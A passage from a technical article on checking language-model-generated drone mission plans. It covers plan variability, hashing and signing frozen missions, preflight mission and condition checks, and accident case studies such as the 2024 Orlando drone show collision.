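The search mission succeeded about as often as it failed, so one successful run would have told a tester very little about the next. Other failures were consistent. In a separate set of runs, AeroEval checked only the code, not the simulated flight. The farm survey started from the wrong edge of the field in all ten of these runs, and the delivery drone flew into a building in eight of ten. A tester who looked only for variation would have rated the farm survey planner highly because it made the same mistake every time.

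AeroEval works in two stages. It first checks the program's syntax, its function calls and whether it appears to match the request, then simulates the flight and judges the path. 44% of runs succeeded with only the first stage, 56% with only the second, and 88% with both. The remaining runs reached the limit on attempts and were handed to a person.

For these missions, the judge of the simulated flight is also a language model, so its verdicts can vary too. Experts had assessed 15 flights, 12 bad and three good. The judge accepted three of the bad flights and made no other errors. When it judged each flight three times from identical input, its verdict stayed the same for 14 of the 15.

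Three programs flew on a real drone, and an expert reviewed each program and supervised the flights. Each mission was flown only once, so these tests could not show how much repeated flights or regenerated plans would differ.

Success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In the earlier AeroGen experiments, o3-mini's first programs succeeded in 64% of runs on the same five types of mission, compared with 34% in AeroEval. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 92% and 42%. AeroGen measured success differently, included some outdoor flights and had only five runs per mission, so neither set of results reliably predicts success rates in a third set-up. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 25 of their AeroGen runs, but their plans may still have differed from run to run, because any path that met the requirements counted as a success for three of the five missions.

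### Different texts, same flight

Comparing the text of two plans can mislead in both directions. For the roof survey, let `goto(x, y)` send the drone to a point x metres east and y metres north of the first corner of the grid. Takeoff, height, speed and landing are the same in every version. Plan A lists the points one by one:

```
goto(0, 0);    hover(10)
goto(60, 0);   hover(10)
goto(120, 0);  hover(10)
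goto(180, 0);  hover(10)
goto(180, 60); hover(10)
... and eleven more lines, ending at (0, 180)
```

Plan B uses a loop that reverses every second row:

```
for row in range(4):
    cols = [0, 60, 120, 180]
    if row % 2 == 1: cols.reverse()
    for x in cols:
        goto(x, 60 * row); hover(10)
```

The two texts have little in common, but they send the drone to the same points in the same order. Plan C is plan B with one character changed, `row % 2 == 2` in place of `row % 2 == 1`. The remainder after dividing by 2 is never 2, so the program never reverses a row, and the drone crosses back over the roof before starting each new row. Plan D also differs from B by one character, `80 * row` in place of `60 * row`, which spreads the rows out and puts the last one 60 m beyond the edge of the grid.

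| Plan | Text compared with B | Path | Duration | Battery margin | Fence margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost entirely different | 1,100 m | 420 s | 120 s | 30 m |
| B | | 1,100 m | 420 s | 120 s | 30 m |
| C | One character | 1,550 m | 510 s | 30 s | 30 m |
| D | One character | 1,220 m | 443 s | 97 s | −30 m |

Plan C visits the same sixteen points as B in a different order, so a comparison that ignores order would miss the difference. Plan D takes only 23 s longer than B, but it would cross the fence.

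### A procedure for comparing plans

To measure how much a planner's plans vary, the tester can proceed as follows.

1. Save the complete prompt, the exact name of the model, all its settings and the replies of any tools. Replay the saved telemetry and map results for every plan instead of fetching new ones.
2. Generate the plans in separate conversations, at both busy and quiet times of day. Switch off any cache that would return a stored answer. Keep every plan, including those that the software can't read, because leaving out the failures would flatter the planner.
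3. Convert each plan to a list of points in metres east, north and above the pad, with the speed and hovering time at each. Fill in any default values. Remove points on a straight leg where the drone neither stops nor changes speed. If the plan is a program, run it in the simulator and record the commands it sends.
4. Compare each plan with a reference, such as the plan that has already passed in simulation. Note the largest distance between corresponding points, any change in their order, and the differences in altitude and duration.
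5. Work out the margin for every requirement, and look at the smallest margin as well as the typical one.

The third step prevents false alarms. For simple navigation tasks, AeroEval requires a flight to have the same number of waypoints as the reference, each within 2 m of its counterpart. That check would reject a plan with one extra waypoint halfway along a straight leg, even though the drone would fly the same path.

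Durations should come from the simulated flight as well as from the plan, because dividing distance by speed leaves out the time spent braking and turning. Margins should be calculated with ordinary geometry. AeroEval's judge had to work out distances from a list of positions and a written description of the obstacles, without a separate geometry tool, which may have contributed to its three false acceptances.

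For an open plan, such as a search for a person, the tester also has to put the simulated person in the same place each time, or the flights will differ even if the plans are identical.

Suppose the tester generates 20 plans for the roof survey and gets 20 different texts. Converted to the common form, they describe only three different flights. Fourteen plans cover the grid row by row, back and forth, and have 120 s to spare. Four cover it column by column, which ends farther from the pad and leaves 107 s. Two fly every row from the same side and leave 30 s. All 20 meet the battery requirement with the 720 s battery. With the old 600 s battery, the last two would overrun by 60 s, so one flight in ten would fail.

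The tester can then change one input, such as the battery reading in the prompt, and generate another 20 plans. If the three flights appear in about the same proportions as before, the change has little effect on the plan. Without the first 20 for comparison, the tester couldn't tell whether a different plan came from the new reading or from chance.

A sample of 20 plans can easily miss a rare one. In the Feynman experiment, eight of 1,000 texts had the less common wording at the 103rd token. A sample of 20 would miss a variant that rare about 85% of the time, so 20 good plans in a row give only a loose upper bound on how often the planner writes a bad one.

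## Freezing and hashing the validated mission

If the aircraft flies the plan that passed in simulation on Tuesday, the operator of the roof survey doesn't need to know how often the model writes a bad plan. But the same plan text can lead to a different flight if a default speed, the launch point or the autopilot's software changes, so the operator has to store these with the text and be able to show later that they are all unchanged. A *hash*, a short value computed from the stored data, makes this quick to check because it changes when the data change.

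The procedure has seven steps:

1. Select the plan that passed. This means the file that the simulator ran, since the model's original reply may differ from it.
2. Resolve every open reference, such as "home" or "the nearest hospital", by writing in the value that the simulation used.
3. Put the plan in one standard form, so that the same mission always produces the same data.
4. Bundle it with everything else that fixes its meaning, such as the geofence and the firmware version.
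5. Compute a hash of the bundle.
6. Sign the hash, so that others can check who approved the mission.
7. Store the bundle with the simulation record, including the margins and the flight logs, and write the hash into that record.

### Open references and the standard form

Many plans leave something for other software to fill in. QGroundControl's *Plan File Format*, which documents the mission files of a widely used ground station program, contains several examples. A survey in such a file can consist of an area's outline, the angle of the flight lines and the camera's data, which together stand for many mission items. An item without its own altitude mode takes the mode set for the whole plan. The file's home position is only a planned one, used when no vehicle is connected. The operator should therefore freeze the nineteen mission items that the ground station sends for the roof survey,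 and keep the original file as a record.

Mission items can also leave values unspecified. For example, MAVLink allows NaN ("not a number") in a parameter for how a fixed-wing aircraft leaves a circle, in which case the autopilot uses its current default. The operator can replace the NaN with a value or freeze the setting that supplies the default.

The same complete plan can be written in many ways. A speed can be 5 or 5.0, and a program may list the altitude before or after the latitude. These differences don't affect the flight, but they change the hash. A standard form prevents this by fixing the order of the fields, the units, the number format and the way to write an empty field. A convenient choice is the set of numbers that MAVLink sends. The standard form has to keep every item and parameter, including a waypoint halfway along a straight leg, which the simplified list of points for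 comparing plans can leave out.

### What belongs in the bundle

PX4 already does some bundling when it checks a mission's feasibility before a flight. According to PX4's *MissionResult (UORB message)*, the check's result includes an identifier for the mission, another for the geofence, and a counter for the home position, so a result for one combination can't be mistaken for a result for another. A frozen bundle applies the same idea to everything the simulation result depends on.

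| Part | What to store | On the day of the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Mission items | Every field, as read back from the aircraft | Must match exactly |
| Geofence | Boundary and the action on a breach | Must match exactly |
| Rally points (alternative places to return to) | Positions, altitudes and their frames of reference | Must match exactly |
| Firmware | Autopilot version and build | Must match exactly |
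| Autopilot parameters | Speeds, return altitude, emergency settings | Must match exactly |
| Sensor calibration | Accepted limits | Must stay within the limits |
| Map and terrain data | The files themselves | Must match exactly |
| Home position | Planned position and height, with limits | Must stay within the limits |
| Battery, payload and wind | Tested limits | Must stay within the limits |
| Requirements | Wording and thresholds | Must match exactly |
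| Simulator | Version, settings and vehicle model | Record only |
| Language model | Exact name, settings and full prompt | Record only |

Quantities that vary from day to day need limits. No two batteries hold exactly the same charge, so a bundle that required exactly Tuesday's 720 s would ground the aircraft for no reason. The roof survey takes 420 s and may use three quarters of the battery, so it needs a battery of at least 560 s. An operator who wants 30 s to spare can set the limit at 600 s. Tuesday's simulation assumed still air, so the operator has to simulate the mission in winds up to 8 m/s before the bundle can allow a wind of that speed.

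The simulator's settings show what the test covered. *ESTIMATOR V1 FIELD SEMANTICS*, the documentation for one flight-estimation tool, lists inputs that the tool accepts but ignores, including the maximum wind speed and the radius within which a waypoint counts as reached. A tester could enter a wind limit of 8 m/s, get a pass and wrongly record the result as evidence about wind.

The language model's name, settings and prompt are *provenance*, a record of where the plan came from. A frozen mission flies without the model, so it doesn't matter if the provider has since replaced it. Provenance becomes useful when someone discovers a fault. An operator who finds that a planner makes the same mistake every time, as o3-mini did with the farm survey, can look up which other stored missions came from it. The prompt may also reveal an error that affected both the plan and its test. If the site description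 puts a mast in the wrong place and the tester builds the simulated roof from the same description, the drone can hit the real mast even though the plan passed.

If a plan queries the language model during the flight, as TypeFly's plans can, the model is still part of the planner, so its name, settings and prompt must exactly match those used in simulation. Even an exact match does not guarantee the same replies.

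Some jobs need more than one mission. The drone delivery company DroneUp typically uses one PX4 mission to reach the delivery site and another to return, because a PX4 mission can't express the delivery itself (Zajac, 2025, *Missionitem Identity And Progress Reporting*). A bundle for such a job should contain both missions, their order and the software that switches between them.

It helps to hash each part separately, then hash the list of hashes. If the final hash changes, the operator can see whether the fence or the mission changed. For wind and battery, the hash covers the limits, and the operator compares the day's measurements with them. The provenance can have its own hash, so that correcting a note about the prompt doesn't change the mission's hash.

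### How MAVLink, PX4 and ArduPilot identify a stored plan

As with geofences, MAVLink requires aircraft to store rally points separately from the mission, so a matching mission says nothing about either.

The protocol has an identifier for each of the three. When an upload finishes, the autopilot includes the new identifier in its acknowledgement. It then keeps broadcasting all three identifiers, so a ground station can detect a change by comparing them with its saved values, without downloading the whole plan. An identifier of zero means there is no plan or the autopilot doesn't support the feature.

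MAVLink calls these identifiers "opaque" because each autopilot can choose how to produce them. A file hash, a checksum and a pseudo-random number are all acceptable. The definition in *opaqueId property*, a software library's reference page, requires only that the identifier change whenever the plan on the vehicle changes. It need not be globally unique, so two different plans may share an identifier, and two aircraft with the same plan may report different ones. The identifier can show that the plan on one aircraft has changed since the last upload, but it can't show that the aircraft holds the plan that passed in simulation.

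PX4's *Mission (UORB message)*, which defines an internal message, includes separate 32-bit identifiers for the mission, the geofence and the safe points (PX4's name for rally points). When an identifier changes, other parts of the flight software reload the corresponding data. PX4 1.14 used 16-bit counters for this purpose. The newer definition gives no formula for the identifiers, but an operator can investigate by uploading plan A, then plan B, then plan A again. If A gets the same identifier both times, the autopilot probably computes it from the plan's contents. If not, the identifier may be a counter or a random number.

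MAVLink's notes on ArduPilot list several departures from the protocol but don't establish whether ArduPilot supplies identifiers. The operator can test a given version by uploading a plan and reading the identifier. If it is still zero after a successful upload, that version doesn't support identifiers, and the ground station has to download the plan to check it.

### Checksums, hashes and signatures

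A checksum is a short number computed from data to catch accidental errors. MAVLink uses a 32-bit checksum called CRC32 for higher-level services such as file transfer, and PX4 applies the same one to its parameters. MAVLink's version starts from a different value than standard CRC32 and leaves out the last step, so an ordinary CRC32 function will usually give a different result for the same data.

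If an accident scrambles a plan, the chance that its CRC32 stays the same is about one in four billion. But CRC32 doesn't protect against deliberate changes. It has no secret key and follows simple arithmetic, so someone who moves a waypoint can calculate how to change 32 bits elsewhere, such as a single unused parameter in a mission item, to restore the old checksum.

A *cryptographic hash* such as SHA-256 closes this gap because it is designed so that finding a second plan with the same hash is infeasible. But someone who can replace both the plan and the hash stored next to it can still go unnoticed. A *digital signature* prevents this. The person who approves the mission signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered plan.

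| Event | CRC32 | SHA-256 | SHA-256 and signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transmission error changes one digit | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone alters the plan and adjusts it to keep the stored value | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone alters the plan and replaces the stored value | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The approver signs an unsafe plan | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If the language model is an agent with access to files and tools, it should not be able to access the private key. Otherwise it could approve its own plans.

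Deliberate changes to a drone's instructions are a practical concern. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which researchers exploited the weak encryption of a drone's Wi-Fi link to inject commands. An attacker with this access might also intercept a request to read the plan back from the drone and return the original plan, whose hash would match. Reading the plan over a cable avoids this problem.

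*Blockchain Enabled Secure Authentication for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes using hashes and signatures for airspace approval. The operator submits a signed flight plan with waypoints, arrival times and the aircraft's registration number. If an automated check approves the plan, the operator receives a credential containing a hash of the plan and a certificate signed by the issuing facility. The drone then broadcasts proof of the approval during the flight. The hash covers only the submitted flight plan, so it would not change if the firmware or terrain data did.

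### Hashing what the aircraft holds

Suppose the planner gives the latitude of the roof survey's first point as 52.123456789°. MAVLink sends latitudes as whole numbers of ten-millionths of a degree, so the ground station has to convert 521234567.89 to a whole number. It sends 521234568 if it rounds and 521234567 if it drops the decimals. The two points are about a centimetre apart, which hardly matters with a fence margin of 30 m, but a hash of the planner's text won't match a hash of either number. Altitudes can change too, because MAVLink sends them as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the closest such number to 20.1 is about 20.1000004.

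According to the MAVLink documentation, ArduPilot rounds some fields when it stores them, so a mission downloaded after a successful upload can differ from the original. ArduPilot also uses item 0 for the home position, so the roof survey's nineteen items become twenty when downloaded. If an upload fails partway through, the aircraft may hold a mixture of the old and new missions.

The operator should therefore compute the hash from the items read back from the aircraft:

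1. Upload the mission, the fence and the rally points, then download all three.
2. Compare the downloaded values with those of the plan that passed. Allow a small difference, such as 2 cm in position, and investigate anything larger.
3. Simulate the downloaded version, so that the evidence applies to the exact numbers on the aircraft.
4. Upload the downloaded version and download it again. If the numbers no longer change, put them in the standard form and hash them.

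The open-source library *mavkit 0.3.0* has a function for the first two steps. It uploads a plan, downloads it and compares the two copies within a tolerance. The comparison leaves out the home position because the autopilot may overwrite it, so the operator has to check that separately.

A hash can't replace the comparison in step 2, because it has no tolerance for small differences. Rounding the values before hashing doesn't provide one. If the standard form rounds altitudes to 0.1 m, 20.04 m becomes 20.0 and 20.06 m becomes 20.1, so two altitudes 2 cm apart produce different hashes, while 20.06 m and 20.14 m, which are 8 cm apart, produce the same hash.

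A read-back can also lose information. A user's report on PX4 1.16.1, *MAVLink commands that silently produce wrong behavior despite accepting the upload*, describes a fault that could affect the sixteen timed hovers of the roof survey. PX4 uses the fourth parameter of the timed hover command both as the aircraft's heading and as a yes-or-no setting for how it leaves the hover, but returns only the yes-or-no setting on download. Headings of 45° and 90° both come back as 1. Two missions that differ only in which way the camera faces would therefore have the same read-back hash, and uploading the downloaded version would change the heading to 1°. Step 2 would catch this, because 90 and 1 are far apart, but step 4 wouldn't, because the second download would also return 1. The operator should keep the file sent to the aircraft, and its hash, as well as the read-back.

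The same report describes a delay command whose duration PX4 loses, so a 30 s pause ends at once. If the roof survey used this command for its hovers, the flight would take 260 s instead of 420 s, and the drone would not stop for its photographs. A simulation that runs the real flight code would show this, but a simulator that interprets the plan with its own code might not. The report identifies the faults from the code and reproduces most of them in simulated flights. A PX4 maintainer confirmed that PX4's handling of the timed hover departs from the standard.

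### Why equal hashes can still mean different flights

Suppose the roof survey flies at 20 m above home, which is the pad on the roof. On Wednesday the pad is blocked, so the operator launches from the car park, 12 m below. The mission items still have the same hash, but the drone now flies only 8 m above the roof and could hit a 10 m mast that it cleared on Tuesday. The bundle therefore needs limits on the height of home as well as its position. Altitudes above sea level would not change with the launch point, but the flight would then depend more on how accurately the aircraft estimates its altitude.

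Two autopilots can interpret the same number differently. According to QGroundControl, if a rally point has an altitude of 50 m, PX4 treats that as the height of the ground there, while ArduPilot treats it as the height at which to fly. An operator who moves a mission from one autopilot to the other needs a new simulation, even if every mission item is the same.

An autopilot can also store an item correctly but not execute it. According to PX4's *Mission Mode* page, PX4 does not necessarily execute every command it reads, partly because some apply only to certain vehicle types. A user's report on ArduPilot, *(Issue) Commands that silently produce wrong behavior despite accepting the upload*, describes a pause command that Copter 4.6.3 accepts, returns correctly on download, and skips in flight. A reply asked the user to test again with a newer version. If a later version executes the command,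 the drone will pause where it previously didn't, even though the mission's hash is unchanged.

Missing terrain data can have a similar effect. The same report describes a command to hold position until the aircraft reaches a given altitude. If Copter can't convert that altitude, for instance because it has no terrain data, it marks the step as complete and flies on without reaching the altitude. A missing terrain file can therefore change the flight even when the mission and firmware both match the bundle.

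The aircraft may also start in the wrong place in the mission. Sayshara, in *fix(mavlink): reset mission sequence on platform restart*, a correction proposed for PX4 in April 2026, describes a case where the autopilot kept its current mission item after a restart. The vehicle could then continue from an old waypoint, such as the landing, instead of the beginning. The mission and its identifiers were unchanged, so the operator should set the current item to the first one before takeoff and check it separately from the hash.

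The operator can learn even less about the flight from the hash of an open plan. If the program is "go to the apple", the operator can hash it along with the image-recognition model and its settings, but the drone's path still depends on the camera images. If the apple was on a table in the middle of the room in simulation and is on a windowsill in the real flight, the same program sends the drone towards the glass. The model might also mistake a red ball for the apple. The bundle should state where the apple may be and what else may be in view, and the simulations have to cover that range. If the operator knows exactly where the apple is before takeoff, it is simpler to replace "the apple" with coordinates and freeze an ordinary list of waypoints.

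### What freezing costs

A frozen mission can't use anything learned after validation. If a crane arrives next to the roof on Wednesday morning, the drone will still fly Tuesday's path unless the operator cancels the flight or the autopilot has a separate system for avoiding obstacles. The operator may also have to cancel if the battery is weaker than the bundle allows, even when a shorter survey would have been safe. If a dark patch shows up near the skylight during the flight, the drone will continue to the next point without a closer look.

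Preparing several missions in advance recovers some of this flexibility. A shorter roof survey, for example, could cover just the first three of the four rows. It would visit twelve points, fly about 900 m and take 340 s, so a battery of 500 s would leave 35 s to spare after the reserve. The operator could simulate and freeze both versions on Tuesday, then choose one on Wednesday by a fixed rule: the full survey with a battery of at least 600 s, the short one with 500 to 600 s, and no flight below that. Each extra version needs its own simulation and hash, and the rule for choosing between them belongs in the bundle. This works for changes the operator can foresee, such as an old battery, but not for unforeseen ones like the crane.

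## Checks between the simulation and takeoff

On Wednesday morning, the operator of the roof survey has a frozen mission, a signed hash and a record of the simulated flights. Before takeoff, two checks show whether that record still applies. The *mission check* tests whether the aircraft holds the mission that passed in simulation. The *conditions check* tests whether the day's wind, battery, airspace, obstacles and launch position are within the ranges the simulations covered.

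Checking the loaded mission and checking the wind are separate steps, though they are easy to confuse because both happen at the launch site in the last half hour before a flight. The aircraft can have the right mission loaded in a gale, or last week's mission on a calm day. An operator can replace a wrong mission in a minute or two, but can only wait for the wind to change.

### Is the tested mission on the aircraft?

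To check the mission, the operator reads it back from the aircraft, converts it to the standard form, and compares its hash with the hash the approver signed. The operator does the same for everything else in the bundle that must match exactly. If any part differs, software should block *arming*, the step that lets the motors start.

A warning on the screen is weaker than a block on arming, because someone in a hurry can dismiss it. MAVLink has a command for automating the block. The aircraft requests authorization to arm from an outside program, which can request whatever data it needs before it replies. An approval includes the number of seconds it remains valid. PX4 has a setting that makes this authorization compulsory. The operator should test the block on the firmware in use by deliberately uploading a wrong mission and trying to arm.

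An operator with several aircraft has to check all of them. If two drones in a fleet of 500 hold the wrong data, a random sample of ten will miss both about 96% of the time. The operator also needs a list that pairs each aircraft's serial number with the hash of its mission. Without it, two drones could hold each other's missions and both hashes would still match approved ones.

### Are the day's conditions within the tested ranges?

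For the roof survey, the conditions check might look like this. The times in the last column are examples, and a gusty site needs shorter ones.

| Condition | Tested range | Check on the day | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Up to 8 m/s at survey height | Measure the average and the gusts | 15 minutes |
| Battery | At least 600 s in still air | Capacity on a recent flight, and present charge | Until someone uses or changes the battery |
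| Airspace | Flight at 20 m above the pad allowed | Read the official notices, including temporary limits | 30 minutes |
| Obstacles | Those in the simulated site, such as the 10 m mast | Look over the roof and the whole route | 1 hour, or until something moves |
| Launch position | On the roof pad, within 2 m of its centre | Look, and compare the position that the aircraft reports | Until someone moves the aircraft |

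The wind reading before takeoff has to measure the same quantity that the simulation used. If the simulated wind blew steadily at 8 m/s, the test doesn't cover wind that averages 8 m/s with gusts of 12. Wind speed also changes with height. The drone flies 20 m above a roof that is 12 m above the car park, so it is 32 m above the ground. By a common rule of thumb for open country, the wind there is about one and a half times as strong as at 2 m. A reading of 6 m/s taken 2 m above the car park could therefore mean 9 m/s at survey height, and air flowing over a building is less regular than the rule assumes.

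The charge indicator can also be misleading. An old battery that lasts 600 s and a new one that lasts 720 s can both show 100%, so the operator needs the capacity measured on a recent flight to tell them apart.

The operator also has to consider the battery and the wind together, because the 600 s battery limit comes from a flight in still air. Suppose the simulations in an 8 m/s wind used as much charge as 480 s of flying in still air. The 720 s battery passes because it may use up to 540 s of its charge, but the 600 s battery fails because it may use only 450 s. The survey needs a battery of at least 640 s in that wind. The bundle should record this as a joint limit, or the operator should run the simulations with the weakest battery and the strongest wind together.

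Temporary airspace limits determine whether and how high the drone may fly, regardless of the margins in the simulation. If the authorities close the area for a police helicopter, the flight cannot go ahead, even though the mission would run perfectly. If they lower the permitted height to 15 m, the survey at 20 m needs a new plan, which would take the drone much closer to the mast.

Every result in the table should have an expiry time, and the drone must land before any result expires. The roof survey takes seven minutes. If the operator measures the wind at 9:00 and the reading is valid for 15 minutes, the drone must take off by 9:08.

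The simulation record also needs an expiry date, because the site changes. A model of a busy industrial roof might be valid for a month, and one of an empty field for a year. When the date passes, the operator can inspect the site again. If nothing relevant has changed, the operator can keep the old simulation and give it a new date. If a new ventilation tower has appeared near the route, the operator has to add it to the model and run the simulation again.

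### The gap between the check and the takeoff

Suppose the mission check passes at 9:00. At 9:04 a colleague at a second ground station uploads a draft with an extra row of points, and at 9:08 the drone takes off and flies the draft. Programmers call this fault *time of check to time of use*. In software, it occurs when a program checks a file and something replaces the file before the program opens it.

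The operator can prevent changes to the mission after it passes simulation by locking uploads. A small program between the ground stations and the autopilot can drop any message that uploads or clears a mission, fence or set of rally points, or that changes a parameter. It must still let through the commands to pause, return and land. The lock has to cover every link to the aircraft, including a spare radio, and for a frozen mission it stays on until landing. If the language model is an agent with a tool for uploading missions, the lock has to block that tool as well.

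This leaves a gap between the end of the check and the start of the lock. To cover it, the operator can note the three MAVLink identifiers during the read-back and confirm that they haven't changed once the lock is on. If the autopilot doesn't supply identifiers, the operator should lock first and read back afterwards.

Restarting the aircraft voids the mission check, because it can change which mission item comes next or restore an old setting. The operator must then repeat the check, even if an audience or client is waiting.

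Nobody can keep the weather from changing, so for the conditions check the operator can only keep the gap before takeoff short. The expiry times limit that gap.

### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, drones collided at a holiday light show in Orlando, Florida, and one of them seriously injured a child. No language model was involved. The operator, Sky Elements, had prepared the show in advance, and the errors occurred during setup at the site.

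The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, describes the last minutes before the show. The crew had laid out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, on a small peninsula in Lake Eola. At first, about five of them did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 on the network about five minutes before showtime, and then restarted the whole fleet. After the restart, all systems showed green except on two drones, which the crew took out of the show.

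The others armed and took off, but they did not rise in even layers. Nobody had sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was misaligned. As the drones moved towards their first formation, some collided and fell. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The drones armed without the final flight paths, so the green status evidently did not depend on them.

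The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show, judging this safer than pausing it and recovering them in the air. When hundreds of drones are flying close together, there may be no good way to stop the show once an error becomes visible, so the checks have to catch errors before takeoff.

The NTSB's final findings followed in September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news account of them, gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to centre the show over the place where the drones stood. The centre in the software was about 5 m off, so the system assigned drones to the wrong paths, and several crossed during takeoff. The heading was also wrong by about 7°, which brought the show about 18 m closer to the spectators. A 7° rotation moves a point 150 m from the centre of rotation by about 18 m. The preliminary report had cited both the unsent file and the misplaced centre, so it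 is unclear how much the file contributed.

The investigators found two more errors. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. Twelve days before the show, the company had reduced its standard geofence buffer from 5 m to 1 m, but the pilot had not updated the laptop, so the fence was too close to the audience.

| Error | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
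| Launch parameter file not sent | Mission check: the hash on every drone would have differed from the approved one |
| New centre on only 498 of 500 drones | Mission check, if it covered every drone |
| Geofence buffer of 5 m instead of 1 m | Mission check, if the approved bundle had the new value |
| Centre about 5 m off | Conditions check: compare the planned launch points with the positions that the drones report |
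| Heading about 7° off | Conditions check: compare the planned direction of the launch grid with its measured direction |

A hash comparison alone could have missed the wrong centre and heading. If the crew had entered these wrong values before computing the approved hash and then sent them to all 500 drones, every hash would have matched, and only a comparison with the actual launch site could have exposed the mistake.

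WDBO reports that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify such settings. The company has since added one and allowed more setup time. In FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*, the company says two licensed pilots will now fly each show and independently confirm the preflight steps. This should help, but if both pilots read the centre off the same laptop and the number is wrong, neither will catch the error. One of them should check it against the drones' reported positions or a measurement on the ground.

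### Air New Zealand flight 901

A mission check can also fail because the operator compares the aircraft with the wrong version of the plan. On 28 November 1979, Air New Zealand flight 901, a sightseeing trip to Antarctica, flew into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people aboard. At a briefing 19 days earlier, the pilots had seen a route over the flat ice of McMurdo Sound, well to the west of the mountain. A few hours before departure, the airline's staff corrected the coordinates of the last waypoint in its flight-planning computer. They believed they were moving it about 2 nautical miles, but because of an old typing error it moved about 27 (50 km), and the new track led straight over the mountain. Nobody told the crew, who entered the new coordinates from that morning's printout.

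New Zealand's chief inspector of accidents attributed the crash mainly to the crew's decision to keep flying low without being certain of their position. In 1981, a royal commission led by the judge Peter Mahon disagreed, finding that the dominant cause was that the coordinates had been changed without the crew being told.

Comparing the aircraft's coordinates with the briefed route would have revealed the difference, but the printout would have matched them exactly because it had changed too. A drone operator should likewise compare the plan loaded on the aircraft with the version that passed in simulation, even if the planning software holds a newer one.

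### India's signed permission

India developed a system in which the drone itself performs a check before it can take off. The aviation authority adopted the first regulations on 1 December 2018, and Beck, Vijeev and Ganapathy (2020), in *Privaros*, describe how the design, called "no permission, no takeoff", works:

1. The operator registers the drone on an online portal, Digital Sky, and marks the intended flight area on a map.
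2. A server checks whether the area overlaps a no-fly zone, such as a military site, or a zone with a height limit, such as the surroundings of an airport.
3. If the authority approves the flight, it issues a permission with a digital signature.
4. The drone receives the permission and can fly only after validating the signature.

At the lowest level of certification, the rules let the drone keep its cryptographic keys in ordinary software. The next level required protected hardware to hold the private keys and carry out the validation, so that an attacker who altered the drone's other software could not simply skip it.

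The permission concerns where the drone may fly. It doesn't show that anyone has tested the plan or measured the wind, but an operator could use the same mechanism to check both. The signed permission would contain the drone's serial number, the mission's hash, the allowed ranges for wind and battery, and an expiry time. The drone would arm only if the signature was valid, the hash matched, and the wind and battery readings were within the allowed ranges.

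This still relies on the autopilot to report its mission accurately, since altered software could return the approved hash and fly a different mission. Beck and colleagues address a related problem by having a drone prove to others which software it is running. In their prototype, the proof covers the companion computer, which runs the applications, but not the flight control board, because such boards lacked the necessary hardware. For a roof survey, controlling who can change the firmware is probably enough.

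Indian law does not appear to require the design at present, but the Drone Rules 2021 let the government mandate its hardware and firmware by a later notice. When the rules were new, the National Law Review found no safety features already mandatory, and Mondaq's *The Drone Rules 2021 Summary and Key Takeaways* reported that the earlier mechanism would not take effect immediately. Manufacturers and operators would have six months to comply after a notice, according to The Quint.

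*The Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025*, a draft law from the Ministry of Civil Aviation (September 2025), takes a similar approach. It would prohibit making, selling or operating a non-exempt drone without the prescribed safety and security features, as well as tampering with those features. But the draft has no legal force, and it leaves the list of features to later notices. Herald Goa's *India Plans Digital Traffic System to Manage Drone Skies Below 1,000 Feet* (2026) reports that the country is preparing a nationwide system for managing low-flying drones. An operator in India should therefore look for a current notice in the official gazette rather than rely on descriptions of the 2018 rules.

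### When a check fails

If the mission check fails, the operator uploads the approved mission again and repeats the check. If it fails again, the aircraft stays on the ground until someone finds the reason.

A failed conditions check is harder to resolve. Suppose the simulations of the roof survey covered wind up to 8 m/s, and the reading at survey height is 10 m/s. The extra 2 m/s can put the planned speed out of reach, even if the simulations gave no sign of a problem. To cover the ground at 5 m/s, the drone needs an airspeed of 13 m/s against an 8 m/s wind and 15 m/s against a 10 m/s wind. If its top speed is 14 m/s, it had 1 m/s to spare in the windiest simulation but now can't keep to the plan. Each 180 m row against the wind takes at least 45 s instead of 36 s, with the motors at their limit and no reserve for gusts.

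The operator has four choices:

| Choice | When it is suitable | Roof survey at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| **Fly another validated mission** | Its tested ranges include all of the day's readings | Possible only if a stored version passed at 10 m/s or more |
| **Wait** | The condition is likely to return to its range soon | Wait until the average and the gusts have stayed within the tested range for 15 minutes, then repeat both checks |
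| **Regenerate and test again** | The condition will last, and there is time to simulate the new plan | Ask for a slower or shorter survey, and simulate it in wind above 10 m/s |
| **Cancel** | None of the other choices is available in time | Come back another day |

The shorter twelve-point survey that the operator froze for weak batteries doesn't automatically count as another validated mission, because it flies at the same 5 m/s and has the same trouble against the wind.

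Regenerating the plan could help if the new one is slower. At 3 m/s over the ground, the drone again needs only 13 m/s through the air. The full survey would then take 567 s, more than the 540 s that the 720 s battery allows. The twelve-point version would take 460 s and leave 80 s to spare, before counting the extra charge used in the wind. Only a simulation can show whether those 80 s are enough, and running one in real time would take almost eight minutes. If the operator can't run it at the site, they need evidence about the planner to fly the new plan.

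Photographs of a warehouse roof are rarely urgent, so it is sensible to wait, and to cancel if the wind doesn't drop in time. The operator should settle this rule, including the latest takeoff time, before travelling to the site. The crew in Orlando had about five minutes between connecting the last drones to the network and the start of the show.

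## Regenerating at takeoff: testing the planner instead of the plan

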